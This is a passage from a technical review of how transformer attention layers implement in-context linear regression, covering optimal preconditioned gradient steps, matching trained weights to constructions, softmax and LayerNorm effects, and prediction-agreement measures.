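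The first two terms can only increase the average error. The true weight vectors $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, so for every training sequence there is an equally likely one with the sign of every label flipped. Flipping the labels also flips the sign of the correct answer $t$ and of the contribution $o$ from the term with $g$, but the first two terms' combined contribution $e$ stays the same. The squared errors on the two sequences are $(o - t + e)^2$ and $(-o + t + e)^2$, and their average is $(o-t)^2 + e^2$. The error is therefore lowest when $e$ is zero. This leaves $g^\top B\,x_{\text{query}}$, which is the prediction after one gradient step from zero, preconditioned by a matrix. Mahankali and colleagues' proof relies on the same symmetry.

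The remaining problem is to find the best preconditioner. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Lambda$. This matrix describes the distribution that produces the inputs, while $S$ describes the inputs in one sequence. Along an eigenvector of $\Lambda$ with variance $c_k$, the layer has to estimate the component $w_k$ of the true weights from the component $g_k$. Without noise,

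$$g_k = S_{kk}\,w_k + \sum_{j\neq k} S_{kj}\,w_j .$$

In a very long sequence $S_{kk}$ equals $c_k$ and the other entries vanish, so dividing $g_k$ by $c_k$ gives $w_k$. In a sequence of $N$ examples, $S_{kk}$ fluctuates around $c_k$ with variance $2c_k^2/N$, and every other direction $j$ leaks into $g_k$ with variance $c_kc_j/N$. If the true weights have unit variance, the multiplier that minimises the squared error is the average of $g_kw_k$ divided by the average of $g_k^2$:

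$$\frac{c_k}{c_k^2 + \frac1N c_k^2 + \frac1N c_k\sum_j c_j} = \frac{1}{\left(1+\frac1N\right)c_k + \frac1N\sum_j c_j}.$$

Collecting these multipliers into a matrix gives $\Gamma^{-1}$, with

$$\Gamma = \left(1+\frac1N\right)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\,I ,$$

where the trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the variances in all directions. This is the matrix that Zhang and colleagues derive, and Ahn and colleagues give the same preconditioner in terms of eigenvalues.

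The leading term, $\Lambda$, cancels the known differences in variance between directions. Plain gradient descent lacks this correction, so with many examples, a step of size 1 gives the weights $\Lambda w$ instead of $w$, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The term $\Lambda/N$ makes the step slightly smaller to allow for the fluctuation of $S$ along each direction. The last term allows for leakage between directions. It is the same in every direction, so it matters most in those with low variance, where it keeps the layer from magnifying what is mostly leakage. Ahn and colleagues compare this term to a regularizer that strengthens when there are few examples or the inputs vary a lot.

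The sizes of these effects are easy to compute for two directions with variances 1 and 0.1:

| Examples per training sequence | Step size, strong direction | Step size, weak direction | Average share of true weight recovered, strong | Average share recovered, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 4.5 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 8.9 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| No limit | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

If all directions have unit variance, $\Gamma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the preconditioned step becomes a plain gradient step with $\eta = N/(N+d+1)$. For ten examples in ten dimensions, $\eta$ is $10/21$, or about 0.48.

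Training stores this matrix in the layer's weights, so the layer applies the same preconditioner to every sequence, even when the inputs have a different covariance and need a different one. The layer also keeps the shrinkage that suited its training sequences. A layer trained on ten examples in ten dimensions predicts on average $10/21$ of the correct answer, even if it averages over thousands of examples at test time, whereas OLS would be exact from the tenth example on. Zhang and colleagues bound the error by a term that falls as $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of test examples, plus a term that falls as $1/N^2$ and does not depend on $M$.

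### What the theorems assume

The three papers differ in their assumptions about the data and in how much they prove about training.

| | Ahn and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Mahankali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Gaussian, covariance $\Lambda$ | Gaussian, covariance $\Lambda$ | Gaussian, covariance $I$ or $\Lambda$ |
| True weights | Gaussian, covariance $I$ | Gaussian, covariance $I$ | Gaussian, covariance $I$ or $\Lambda^{-1}$ |
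| Label noise | None | None | Gaussian |
| Best preconditioner, up to scale | $\Gamma^{-1}$ | $\Gamma^{-1}$ | $I$ or $\Lambda^{-1}$ |
| Does training provably reach the optimum? | Not addressed | Yes, from a special starting point | Not addressed |

Mahankali and colleagues obtain $\Lambda^{-1}$ instead of $\Gamma^{-1}$ because their true weights are larger in the directions where the inputs vary less. Rescaling the inputs to unit variance therefore also gives the true weights unit variance, which reduces the problem to the isotropic case. The preconditioner thus depends on the distributions of both the inputs and the true weights.

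Ridge regression is the best possible predictor for the paper's noisy data, and the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's induced weight vector and the ridge solution. Training therefore pushes the layer towards ridge regression, and one gradient step is the closest it can get. For isotropic data with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best step size is $\eta = N/(N+d+1+\sigma^2)$, so more noise calls for a smaller step.

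None of these theorems covers the inputs that von Oswald and colleagues used in their main experiments, which were uniform on $(-1,1)$. The calculation above still applies because it uses only the averages of $S$ and $S^2$. For independent coordinates with the same symmetric distribution, both averages are multiples of the identity matrix, so the best layer takes a plain gradient step. With ten examples in ten dimensions, its step size is about 1.52 and its squared error is 49.5% of that from always predicting zero.

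A proof that a step is optimal does not guarantee that training will find it, since the loss is not convex and training could get stuck. Zhang and colleagues address this for gradient flow on an unlimited supply of training sequences. They prove that the products of the layer's matrices converge to

$$W_K^\top W_Q = \frac1s\begin{pmatrix}\Gamma^{-1} & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad PW_V = s\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad s = \left[\operatorname{tr}(\Gamma^{-2})\right]^{1/4}.$$

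The factor $s$ cancels in the prediction. Its value here makes the two matrices equal in size because they started at equal size. The lower-right entry of $PW_V$ is positive because Zhang and colleagues read the prediction from the label entry without changing its sign.

The theorem requires a small enough starting scale and a starting pattern in which the only non-zero entry of $PW_V$ is the lower-right one and $W_K^\top W_Q$ is zero outside its upper-left block. With this pattern, the untrained layer already computes a gradient step with an arbitrary preconditioner. The theorem therefore shows how training finds the right preconditioner, but not how it would remove the terms with $S$ and the squared labels if they were present at the start. Zhang and colleagues leave other starting points to future work. Von Oswald and colleagues started from small random values in all the matrices and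 still found weights close to the construction.

### The same step when the labels are not linear

Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear labels with $y_i = f(x_i)$ plus noise, where $f$ is a random nonlinear function. They proved that the best single layer still predicts $\eta\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$, where $\eta$ includes the factor $1/N$. This is a gradient step for linear regression, although the step size may differ from the one for linear labels.

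The proof assumes isotropic Gaussian inputs and a distribution of functions with two symmetries: $f$ and $-f$ are equally likely, and rotating the inputs doesn't change how likely any function is. A randomly drawn neural network with Gaussian weights in its first and last layers meets both conditions. The earlier calculation then still applies. The first symmetry removes the two terms that don't change sign when the labels do, and the second forces $B$ to be a multiple of the identity matrix, because any other matrix would weight some directions more than others. If every $f$ depended on the same single coordinate of the input, for instance, the distribution would lack rotational symmetry and the best $B$ would give that coordinate more weight.

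A simple case suggests that this result is not evidence that gradient descent is a robust choice across many kinds of data. Suppose $f(x)$ is either $\lVert x\rVert^2 - d$ or its negative, with equal probability. Both symmetries hold. With little noise, one labelled example is enough to tell which function applies, and a suitable algorithm could then predict every other label almost perfectly. But these functions have no linear part, so the best step size for the layer is zero and it predicts zero for every query. The theorem still holds here, with a step of size zero. The predictor keeps the same form because the architecture can express little else, which is also the explanation Mahankali and colleagues suggest.

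Zhang and colleagues trained the layer on linear problems and tested it on problems with nonlinear labels. Its error approaches that of the best linear predictor for the new labels when the training and test sequences are long enough and their inputs come from the same distribution.

### Which algorithms the layer could have learned

A single linear attention layer cannot implement OLS. If we multiply the input and label of every example by the same number $c$, the same weight vectors fit the examples as before, so OLS returns the same answer. But each term in the attention layer multiplies one entry from a key by one entry from a value, so the layer's induced weight vector is multiplied by $c^2$. No choice of layer weights can make the two vectors equal for every $c$ unless both are zero. Mahankali and colleagues make the same point about ridge regression, which requires a matrix inverse,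 while the layer's weight vector is at most a quadratic function of the inputs.

A single layer also cannot perform more than one step of gradient descent. Two steps of size $\eta$ from zero give the weights $2\eta g - \eta^2 Sg$, and the product $Sg$ grows as $c^4$. Iterative Newton, as Fu and colleagues define it, starts from a multiple of $Sg$, so a single layer cannot compute even that initial estimate.

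A match between a trained layer and one-step gradient descent therefore confirms that training found the best function in a narrow class. Training could have failed to find it, and von Oswald and colleagues' experiments are useful evidence that it didn't. But the match isn't evidence against OLS, ridge regression or Newton's method as descriptions of what transformers do, because the layer would match one-step gradient descent whether or not larger networks use those methods.

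The match also doesn't show whether the layer learned plain or preconditioned gradient descent, because the inputs in the main experiments had equal variance in every direction, which makes the best preconditioned step a plain step. The theorems predict that a layer trained on inputs with unequal variances would depart from plain gradient descent. The claim that a layer learns "gradient descent" is therefore best read as a claim about the optimum for a particular data distribution.

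### Other descriptions of the same formula

With $\eta = 1$, the formula $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$ is the averaging method that Garg and colleagues used as a weak baseline. The idea behind that method involves no optimization. The method estimates the weight vector by the average of $y_ix_i$, which approaches the true vector over many examples if the inputs are isotropic with unit variance. In the worked example, it also gives $(1.5, 0.5)$.

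In the kernel-smoothing description, the similarity between an input and the query is their inner product. In the worked example, the first label gets weight 0 and the second gets weight 3, and dividing the weighted sum of the labels by 2, the number of examples, gives 1.5. The usual kernel smoother would divide by the sum of the weights instead. Von Oswald and colleagues show that the description still holds if a feed-forward network first transforms each input $x$ into features $m(x)$. The kernel is then the inner product of the features, and the layer takes a gradient step for a linear model on those features.

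The formula is the same in each case, so a single layer's outputs and weights are not evidence for one description over another. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that the kernel-smoothing view is limited because it comes from looking at only one layer. In a deeper network, the gradient descent account explains why the example labels should turn into residuals, which the next layer can then fit. The kernel-smoothing view does not explain this. However, whether the labels become residuals depends on the sign convention. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the layer adds its prediction to each label, so with the same step size the labels 2 and 1 in the worked example would become 3.5 and 3 instead of 0.5 and $-1$. The query's prediction is still 1.5. Training a one-layer network only on that prediction therefore gives it no incentive to produce residuals unless the experimenter adds a sign change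 at the end.

A recurrent network, which processes tokens one at a time and carries a state of fixed size, can do the same computation without attention. Because $g$ is a running sum, the network can add $y_ix_i$ to its state at each example and multiply the total by the query at the end. This requires multiplying two of its own signals, which gated recurrent networks can do. Zucchet and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, found that such networks learn the same step when trained on the task. The step therefore seems to depend more on the task and the ability to multiply and add than on anything specific to transformers.

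### Whether the layer is an optimizer

The term "mesa-optimizer", which von Oswald and colleagues use, fits a single layer poorly because Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicit objective. The layer contains only the products of errors and inputs that result from differentiating the squared error, not the squared error itself.

A linear attention layer can take a gradient descent step on squared error, but not on absolute error. For absolute error, the first step from zero is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(y_i)\,x_i$. The layer cannot compute the sign of a label for any choice of weights, because its output is a polynomial in the token entries. It therefore implements gradient descent on squared error as one fixed computation, not as a general gradient descent procedure applied to squared error.

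One argument for the term is that the computation lowers a well-defined loss, and programmers call the same arithmetic an optimization algorithm when they write it themselves. The definition also doesn't require the objective to be replaceable. Such a requirement would leave unclear cases, such as a network that could switch among three losses depending on the input.

Another objection is that the layer does not model how its outputs affect the world, while much of the concern about mesa-optimizers is about systems that do. If this disqualified the layer as an optimizer, it would also disqualify the gradient descent that trains neural networks. The objection is fair when applied to safety, since a layer that fits a regression line gives no evidence of a network that pursues goals. The objection about fixed objectives is harder to answer, because the definition itself requires an explicit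 objective.

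## Matching trained weights to the construction up to symmetries

In theory, the best single linear attention layer for isotropic data takes one plain gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training finds such a layer by comparing trained weights with their construction. Weights are more direct evidence about the computation than predictions are. But many sets of weights compute the same function, so a comparison only makes sense after correcting for this. Also, half of the numbers in the comparison have no effect on the prediction.

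### Different weights, same function

With ten inputs and one label, a token has 11 entries. The key, query, value and projection matrices are each 11 by 11, which makes 484 weights in all. The layer changes token $j$ as follows:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + PW_V\Big(\sum_i e_ie_i^\top\Big)W_K^\top W_Q\,e_j .$$

The four matrices affect the layer's output only through the products $W_{KQ}=W_K^\top W_Q$ and $W_{PV}=PW_V$. For any invertible matrix $R$, the matrices $RW_Q$ and $(R^{-1})^\top W_K$ have the same key-query product as $W_Q$ and $W_K$. In two dimensions, for example, the key and query matrices could both be the identity, or both could swap the two coordinates. The product is the identity either way, although the swap matrix differs from the identity in all four entries. Training starts from random values, and nothing in training favors the factors used in the construction, so two layers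 with identical outputs could have very different raw weights.

Comparing the two products removes this ambiguity and leaves 242 numbers, though a scale factor can still move from one product to the other.

### The scaling correction and the midpoint

Von Oswald and colleagues use the key-query product $W_{KQ}$ to fix the scale of the trained weights. In the construction, this product is the identity matrix with its last diagonal entry set to zero. They divide the trained $W_{KQ}$ by the mean $\beta$ of its diagonal and multiply $W_{PV}$ by $\beta$. This leaves the layer's output unchanged and gives its key-query product the same scale as the construction's.

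Von Oswald and colleagues then average the corrected products with those of the construction, entry by entry, and run the layer with the averaged weights. They report that this layer has the same loss as both the trained layer and one gradient step, for several problem sizes with as many examples as dimensions.

Without the correction, the midpoint can fail even when the two layers are equivalent. Suppose each product were a single number. The pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(4, \tfrac14)$ both multiply to 1, but their midpoint, $(2.5, 0.625)$, multiplies to 1.5625. The averaged layer would take a step 56% too long. If the original layers used the best step size for ten examples in ten dimensions, averaging them would raise the expected squared error from 49.5% to 65.5% of the error from always predicting zero.

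A difference in sign would be worse. The pair $(-1,-1)$ also multiplies to 1, but averaging it with $(1,1)$ gives $(0,0)$, so the averaged layer would predict zero for every query. Dividing by the mean of the diagonal also handles this case, because $\beta$ is then negative.

Including the last diagonal entry in the mean makes little difference. That entry is zero in the construction, so the other ten become 1.1 instead of 1, but the midpoint's step is only 0.2% too long.

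### What the 242 entries test

To see which entries matter, we can split the two products into blocks:

$$W_{KQ}=\begin{pmatrix}A & *\\ r^\top & *\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{PV}=\begin{pmatrix} * & *\\ u^\top & v\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $A$ is a $10\times10$ matrix, $r$ and $u$ are vectors of length 10, and $v$ is a number. The stars mark entries that cannot affect the prediction. The last column of $W_{KQ}$ multiplies the query token's label entry, which is zero. The first ten rows of $W_{PV}$ change only the query token's input part, but a one-layer model reads its prediction from the label entry.

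Up to the sign convention, the full prediction is

$$N\left[\,v\,g^\top A\,x_{\text{query}} + (u^\top g)(r^\top x_{\text{query}}) + u^\top S A\,x_{\text{query}} + v\,\overline{y^2}\,r^\top x_{\text{query}}\right],$$

where $g$ is the average of $y_ix_i$, $S$ is the covariance matrix of the examples and $\overline{y^2}$ is the average squared label. One-step gradient descent needs only the first term, with $A$ proportional to the identity. The other three vanish if $r$ and $u$ are zero.

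| Block | Entries | Value in the construction | Meaning of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 100 | Identity | The step has the same size in every direction |
| $r$ | 10 | 0 | The examples' labels do not affect the attention weights |
| $u$ | 10 | 0 | Gradient descent starts from zero weights |
| $v$ | 1 | $-\eta/N$ | The step size is right |
| Last column of $W_{KQ}$ | 11 | 0 | None for the prediction |
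| First ten rows of $W_{PV}$ | 110 | 0 | None for the prediction |

The prediction therefore depends on 121 of the 242 entries. One combination of these is the arbitrary scale, and another is the step size, which von Oswald and colleagues tuned separately for gradient descent. The remaining 119 conditions test the algorithm's form. Of these, 99 require $A$ to be proportional to the identity, and 20 require $r$ and $u$ to be zero.

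The entry for $u$ follows from the construction, where the last row of $W_{PV}$ is $\frac{\eta}{N}(w_0^\top, -1)$. A layer with a nonzero $u$ would compute the gradient at a nonzero starting weight vector $w_0$. A nonzero $r$ has no counterpart in gradient descent on squared error, because it would make the query's attention to an example depend on the size of that example's label.

### What small initial weights explain

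The 121 entries without effect are all zero in the construction. They should also be close to zero in the trained layer, whatever algorithm it has learned, because training starts with weights close to zero. Von Oswald and colleagues drew the initial weights of a one-layer model from a truncated normal distribution with standard deviation 0.002, then trained it with Adam, a standard optimizer, without regularisation.

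The last column of $W_{KQ}$ equals $W_K^\top$ times the last column of $W_Q$. That column of $W_Q$ only multiplies zero, so its gradient is exactly zero and Adam never changes it. The first ten rows of $W_{PV}$ come from the first ten rows of $P$, which also have zero gradient and keep their tiny initial values.

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a study of one-layer softmax attention, points out that training still updates the entries that have no effect. In von Oswald and colleagues' layer this happens because $W_K$ and $W_V$ change, but each of these entries remains a sum of trained weights multiplied by tiny fixed ones. If the diagonal of $W_{KQ}$ ends up at 0.1 before the correction, with $W_K$ and $W_Q$ contributing equally, the entries in the last column are typically 0.6% of the diagonal. Von Oswald and colleagues also mention fan-in scaling,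 which could mean that 0.002 is a variance to divide by the number of inputs. In that case the figure is about 4%, which is still small.

Small initial weights are therefore enough to keep these entries near zero. If the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.3, the same calculation would give entries in the last column about as large as those on the diagonal. The layer could still make exactly the same predictions as gradient descent, but a plot of its weights would look quite different from the construction.

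The vectors $r$ and $u$ also start close to zero, but they do receive gradients, so training could move them. The term $(u^\top g)(r^\top x_{\text{query}})$ equals $g^\top(ur^\top)x_{\text{query}}$, which has the same form as the gradient descent term. Early in training, while the predictions are still too small, the loss therefore falls if $u$ and $r$ grow together in suitable directions. The last two terms of the prediction counteract this, because they add error whenever $u$ or $r$ is nonzero. Finding $r$ and $u$ near zero after training would therefore be informative in a way that the zeros elsewhere are not.

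The starting values should not be exactly zero for this test. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) analyses training in a similar linear attention model and simplifies the theory by starting some weights at zero, since the model can reach the minimum loss without them. But if $r$ and $u$ both start at exactly zero, their expected gradients are also zero, because flipping the sign of every label reverses the gradients. Both weights would then stay at zero, and the test would not show whether training drives them there from other starting values.

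### How close the match is

Von Oswald and colleagues present the weight evidence as heat maps of the matrix entries and as loss curves. They say that the corrected products of a trained layer perfectly resemble the construction, but in the main text they write more cautiously that the weights "(approximately) coincide". They use five random seeds for the loss comparisons. They report no numerical distance between the trained and constructed weights, and no weight comparison for a layer that should not match, such as one trained on a different task.

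A distance between the trained weights and the construction would have been useful because the loss is not very sensitive to errors in the weights. Suppose the corrected block is $I+E$ instead of $I$, and the other entries are exactly right. Let $\epsilon = \|E\|_F / \|I\|_F$, where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With ten examples in ten dimensions, the expected squared error rises by a fraction of about $\epsilon^2$. Weights 10% away from the construction would raise the loss by only 1%, which would be hard to see on a loss curve.

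The midpoint's loss is even less sensitive, because averaging with the construction halves $E$. The same 10% discrepancy would raise it by only a quarter of a percent. Heat maps would reveal some errors that barely change the loss. If the whole discrepancy were in one diagonal entry, that entry would be off by 0.32 and would stand out, but if it were spread evenly over all 100 entries, each would be off by only 0.03, and neither the heat map nor the loss would show it clearly.

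The midpoint test comes from research on larger networks, where two good solutions can have a region of high loss between them, so a low loss at the midpoint is evidence that the solutions are alike. A single linear attention layer has only one best set of effective weights, apart from the scale. A trained layer that reaches the minimum loss must have those weights, so after the correction, its midpoint with the construction must also have a low loss. For one layer, the midpoint therefore adds little to the finding that the trained layer's loss equals that of gradient descent. The test could show more in deeper models, but the correction is too simple for the five-layer model.

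In a further experiment that partly serves as a control, Von Oswald and colleagues trained the layer on fixed sets of 128, 512, 2,048 or 8,192 regression problems instead of drawing new ones at every step. With very few problems, the trained layer did not match gradient descent. With more than 2,048, the agreement was almost perfect. This is probably because 128 problems provide only 128 labels, while the layer has 120 effective parameters once the scale is fixed, so it can fit peculiarities of the sample. The architecture therefore doesn't force a match, and the measures can detect a mismatch. However, they measure loss and agreement between predictors, so they don't provide the missing distance between weights.

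The result also depends on training for long enough. In a separate run with ten seeds, the loss for some seeds barely moved for a long time and then dropped suddenly to the level of gradient descent. With two heads instead of one, the layer converged quickly for all seeds.

### What isotropic inputs hide

The block proportional to the identity is the largest part of the informative evidence, but when inputs are isotropic, it has the same form under plain and preconditioned gradient descent. In von Oswald and colleagues' heat maps, a layer that has adapted to its training data therefore looks the same as one that would take plain gradient descent steps on any data.

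Ahn and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two, and measured the distance numerically. They used 20 examples in five dimensions, with input variances of 1, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 1 along randomly rotated axes, and true weights that varied more where the inputs varied less. The model had three linear attention layers. They fixed the entries corresponding to $r$, $u$ and $v$ in advance, so training could change only a matrix $A_\ell$ in each layer. Their measure of how far a matrix $M$ is from a plain gradient step was

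$$\operatorname{Dist}(M, I) = \min_\alpha \frac{\lVert M-\alpha I\rVert_F}{\lVert M\rVert_F}.$$

Minimizing over $\alpha$ removes the arbitrary scale, so the measure is 0 for a plain step of any size. With these variances, it would be 0.78 for a matrix proportional to the inverse of the input covariance $\Sigma$, so it distinguishes the two algorithms well.

Ahn and colleagues applied the measure to each $A_\ell$ and to $\Sigma^{1/2}A_\ell\Sigma^{1/2}$, which is a multiple of the identity exactly when $A_\ell$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$. Averaged over five runs, the distance for $\Sigma^{1/2}A_\ell\Sigma^{1/2}$ fell during training, while the distance for $A_\ell$ stayed roughly constant. The layers had learned preconditioned steps rather than plain ones, which cannot be distinguished when inputs are isotropic. Because the other weights were fixed, the experiment does not test whether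 training would remove the cross terms.

### Softmax attention needs two heads

Standard transformers use softmax attention, which changes both the algorithm and the meaning of the weights. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match the loss of one gradient step, even after they tuned the learning rate and the initial weights. Adding a second head reduced the gap considerably.

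A first-order expansion explains the difference. Suppose a head has $\omega I$ in the upper-left block of its key-query product and $\mu$ in the lower-right entry of $W_{PV}$, with no cross terms. Its prediction is

$$\mu\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\exp(\omega\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}})}{\sum_i \exp(\omega\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}})} .$$

If the exponents are small, $\exp(z)$ is close to $1+z$. Applying this to the numerator and denominator and keeping terms up to first order in $\omega$ gives

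$$\mu\,\bar y + \mu\omega\left(g^\top x_{\text{query}} - \bar y\,\bar x^\top x_{\text{query}}\right),$$

where $\bar y$ and $\bar x$ are the averages of the example labels and inputs. The term with $g$ is the gradient step. The term $\mu\bar y$ is an unwanted offset that is the same for every query. A larger $\omega$ makes the offset less important relative to the step, but it also makes the expansion less accurate.

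A second head with weights $-\omega$ and $-\mu$ solves the problem. Its offset is $-\mu\bar y$, which cancels the first head's, while the two first-order terms add up:

$$2\mu\omega\left(g^\top x_{\text{query}} - \bar y\,\bar x^\top x_{\text{query}}\right).$$

All the even powers of $\omega$ cancel as well, so the largest remaining error in the approximation is of third order.

Von Oswald and colleagues looked for this cancellation in the weights of a trained two-head layer. They multiplied each head's key-query product by the lower-right entry of its $W_{PV}$. Each resulting matrix was only approximately diagonal, but the off-diagonal entries had nearly opposite values in the two heads, so the sum of the two matrices was close to diagonal, as the construction requires.

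In the expansion, only the sum of the heads' scaled key-query products affects the gradient term to first order, which is why the heads had to be added together. Individual heads can have any off-diagonal entries that cancel in this sum. These entries do not cancel at second order, so there is some pressure during training to remove them, but training had not removed them completely in this layer. Two such heads also matched gradient descent less closely than linear attention did, in both loss and agreement.

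### Sizes as well as patterns

He and colleagues report numerical values, which the earlier heat maps lacked. They trained one-layer softmax models on 40 noisy examples in five dimensions for 500,000 steps, starting from PyTorch's default random weights. In every trained model, the upper-left block of each key-query product was close to a multiple of the identity, and the cross terms were close to zero. This pattern appeared early in training and persisted. Each head was close to diagonal on its own, unlike in von Oswald and colleagues' two-head layer.

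| | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Size of $\omega$ | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Size of $\mu$ | 1.42 | 3.50 |
| Typical size of the exponent | 1.2 | 0.28 |

The typical exponent is $\omega\sqrt5$, where $\sqrt5$ is the standard deviation of the inner product of two inputs in five dimensions. Replacing $\exp(z)$ by $1+z$ is a good approximation at 0.28 but a poor one at 1.2, where $\exp(z)$ is 3.3 and $1+z$ is 2.2. The single head is therefore a kernel smoother that gives much more weight to examples similar to the query, not an approximate gradient step.

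But both models have the same pattern of weights, with an identity block and no cross terms. In linear attention, this pattern is enough to identify a gradient step because the scale of $W_{KQ}$ is arbitrary. With softmax, the scale changes the function, so dividing $W_{KQ}$ by the mean of its diagonal, as von Oswald and colleagues did for linear attention, would remove the information that separates the two models.

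For two heads, the expansion predicts a step size of $2\mu\omega$, and the trained weights give 0.887. The best step size according to He and colleagues' approximate theory is

$$\eta = \frac{1}{1+(1+\sigma^2)d/N},$$

which is 0.879 for their data, with noise variance $\sigma^2=0.1$. The trained weights are within 1% of this prediction, which is more precise evidence than a visual comparison of heat maps.

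The individual values of $\omega$ and $\mu$ matter less than their product. In the approximate theory, the loss keeps falling as $\omega$ shrinks towards zero and $\mu$ grows to compensate, but so slightly that the final $\omega$ depends on details such as the learning rate and training length. He and colleagues also replaced the exponential with other functions that are nearly linear around zero, such as $1+\tanh(z)$ and $(1+Cz)^2$. The trained $\omega$ then ranged from 0.13 to 0.37 and $\mu$ from 1.7 to 3.5, but the implied step size stayed between 0.88 and 1.01. The values near 1.01 are about 15% above the theoretical optimum, so the close match found with the exponential does not hold for every function they tried.

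Models with more heads can implement the same predictor in more ways. In a model with four heads, one had positive weights, two had negative weights and one had weights near zero. The two negative heads together acted like the single negative head in the two-head model, because their $\mu$ values added up to about the same total and $\omega$ was the same size. Comparing these models head by head would show large differences, although their predictions are nearly identical.

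### The step that softmax attention takes

The two-head formula is not exactly the gradient step of the construction. The extra term $-\bar y\,\bar x^\top x_{\text{query}}$ has the same effect as subtracting the average input from every example input, so the prediction becomes

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top x_{\text{query}} .$$

He and colleagues call this debiased gradient descent. The true inputs have mean zero, so the subtraction only removes useful information, roughly as much as one example provides. For noiseless Gaussian data in ten dimensions with ten examples, the lowest error of a single step, relative to always predicting zero, is 52.4% for plain gradient descent and 55% for the debiased version. This difference could account for part of the gap that von Oswald and colleagues still found with two heads. With 40 examples in five dimensions, the errors are 13.0% and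 13.3%. This is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that the error curves of plain gradient descent, debiased gradient descent and the trained model coincide, so the curves can't be used to tell which version the model implements. The evidence for the debiased version is the form of the softmax together with the small trained value of $\omega$.

Softmax attention has one advantage over linear attention, which is that its denominator automatically divides by the number of examples, while a linear layer has the factor $1/N$ built into its weights. A linear layer trained on 40 examples would therefore take a step 2.5 times too long if it received 100. He and colleagues trained both kinds of layer on 40 examples and tested them on 10 to 100. Beyond 40, the linear layer's error rose, while the error of the softmax layers kept falling.

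They also trained a two-head model on correlated inputs, where the correlation between two coordinates halved with each additional position between them. The key-query blocks were no longer multiples of the identity, but the cross terms still vanished and the two heads still had opposite signs. The model had learned a preconditioned step, like Ahn and colleagues' linear layers.

He and colleagues then asked which preconditioner the model had learned. One candidate, the inverse of the input covariance, has nonzero entries only on the diagonal and directly next to it. Another, the best preconditioner for a limited number of examples, also has small entries one place further out. The trained blocks had such entries, and He and colleagues conjecture that the model learns this second matrix. But in theory these entries should be only about 2.6% as large as those on the diagonal for their data,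 and the comparison again relies on heat maps. The evidence for preconditioning is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this particular preconditioner.

### LayerNorm weakens the match

Standard transformers also apply LayerNorm before attention. For each token, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, then usually applies a learned scale and shift. Von Oswald and colleagues added LayerNorm to a single linear attention layer and found that the layer had a higher loss than one gradient step and matched that step less closely. They found that more heads did not help substantially, and they suggest that normalising the tokens destroys information about the inputs and labels.

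In the worked example with two inputs per token, LayerNorm turns the first example token, $(1, 0, 2)$, into $(0, -1.22, 1.22)$. It turns the second, $(1, 1, 1)$, into $(0, 0, 0)$ because all its entries are equal, so everything specific to that example is lost. The query tokens $(0, 3, 0)$ and $(0, 6, 0)$ both become $(-0.71, 1.41, -0.71)$. One-step gradient descent with $\eta=1$ predicts 1.5 for the first query and 3 for the second, but a layer that receives the same normalised token for both must give the same answer. Therefore, no choice of weights or number of heads can make a single attention layer after LayerNorm compute an exact gradient step.

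Losing the query's length matters less in ten dimensions than the example suggests, because for inputs uniform on $(-1,1)$ that length varies by only about 14% around its average. LayerNorm distorts the labels more, because a large label increases the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides it by. This may be why the agreement with gradient descent was weaker but did not disappear.

With LayerNorm, the label entry of the normalised query token is generally not zero, as the example shows, so the last column of $W_{KQ}$ now affects the prediction. A weight comparison for such a layer would have to include that column's 11 entries.

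## Agreement of predictions and of sensitivities to the query

Theory gives a formula for the weights of a single linear attention layer, so an experimenter can compare the trained weights with it. There is no such formula for a 16-layer transformer with softmax, so researchers instead compare its predictions, and how they change with the query, with those of known algorithms. These measures work for any architecture, but several of them measure the same quantity. Also, any network with low error will agree with the best possible predictor, whatever algorithm it uses.

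### The measures

Akyürek and colleagues use two measures. The squared prediction difference between algorithms $A$ and $B$ is

$$\text{SPD}(A,B) = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat y_A(x) - \hat y_B(x))^2\right],$$

averaged over random sets of examples and random queries $x$. The implicit linear weight difference compares induced weight vectors instead. To find a predictor's induced weight vector, they fix one set of examples, record the predictor's outputs on many queries, and fit a linear model to those outputs. The measure is the average squared distance between the vectors of the two algorithms. For an algorithm such as ridge regression, which already returns a weight vector, they use that vector directly.

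They divide both measures by the number of dimensions. Their labels have a variance equal to the number of dimensions, so on this scale a model that always predicts zero has a squared error of 1. A difference of 0.01 means two sets of predictions typically differ by a tenth of the size of a label.

Von Oswald and colleagues use three measures. The prediction distance is the absolute difference between the two models' predictions, averaged over tasks. The other two measures compare the models' sensitivities to the query, $\partial\hat y/\partial x_{\text{query}}$, using the length of the difference between them and the cosine of the angle between them.

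### Different views of one vector

Suppose two predictors are linear in the query $x$, so that $\hat y_A = w_A^\top x$ and $\hat y_B = w_B^\top x$, where the weight vectors depend on the examples. Each predictor's sensitivity to the query, the gradient of its prediction with respect to $x$, is then its weight vector, which is the same for every query.

The prediction difference depends on the same vectors. With $\delta = w_A - w_B$ and queries that have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_q$,

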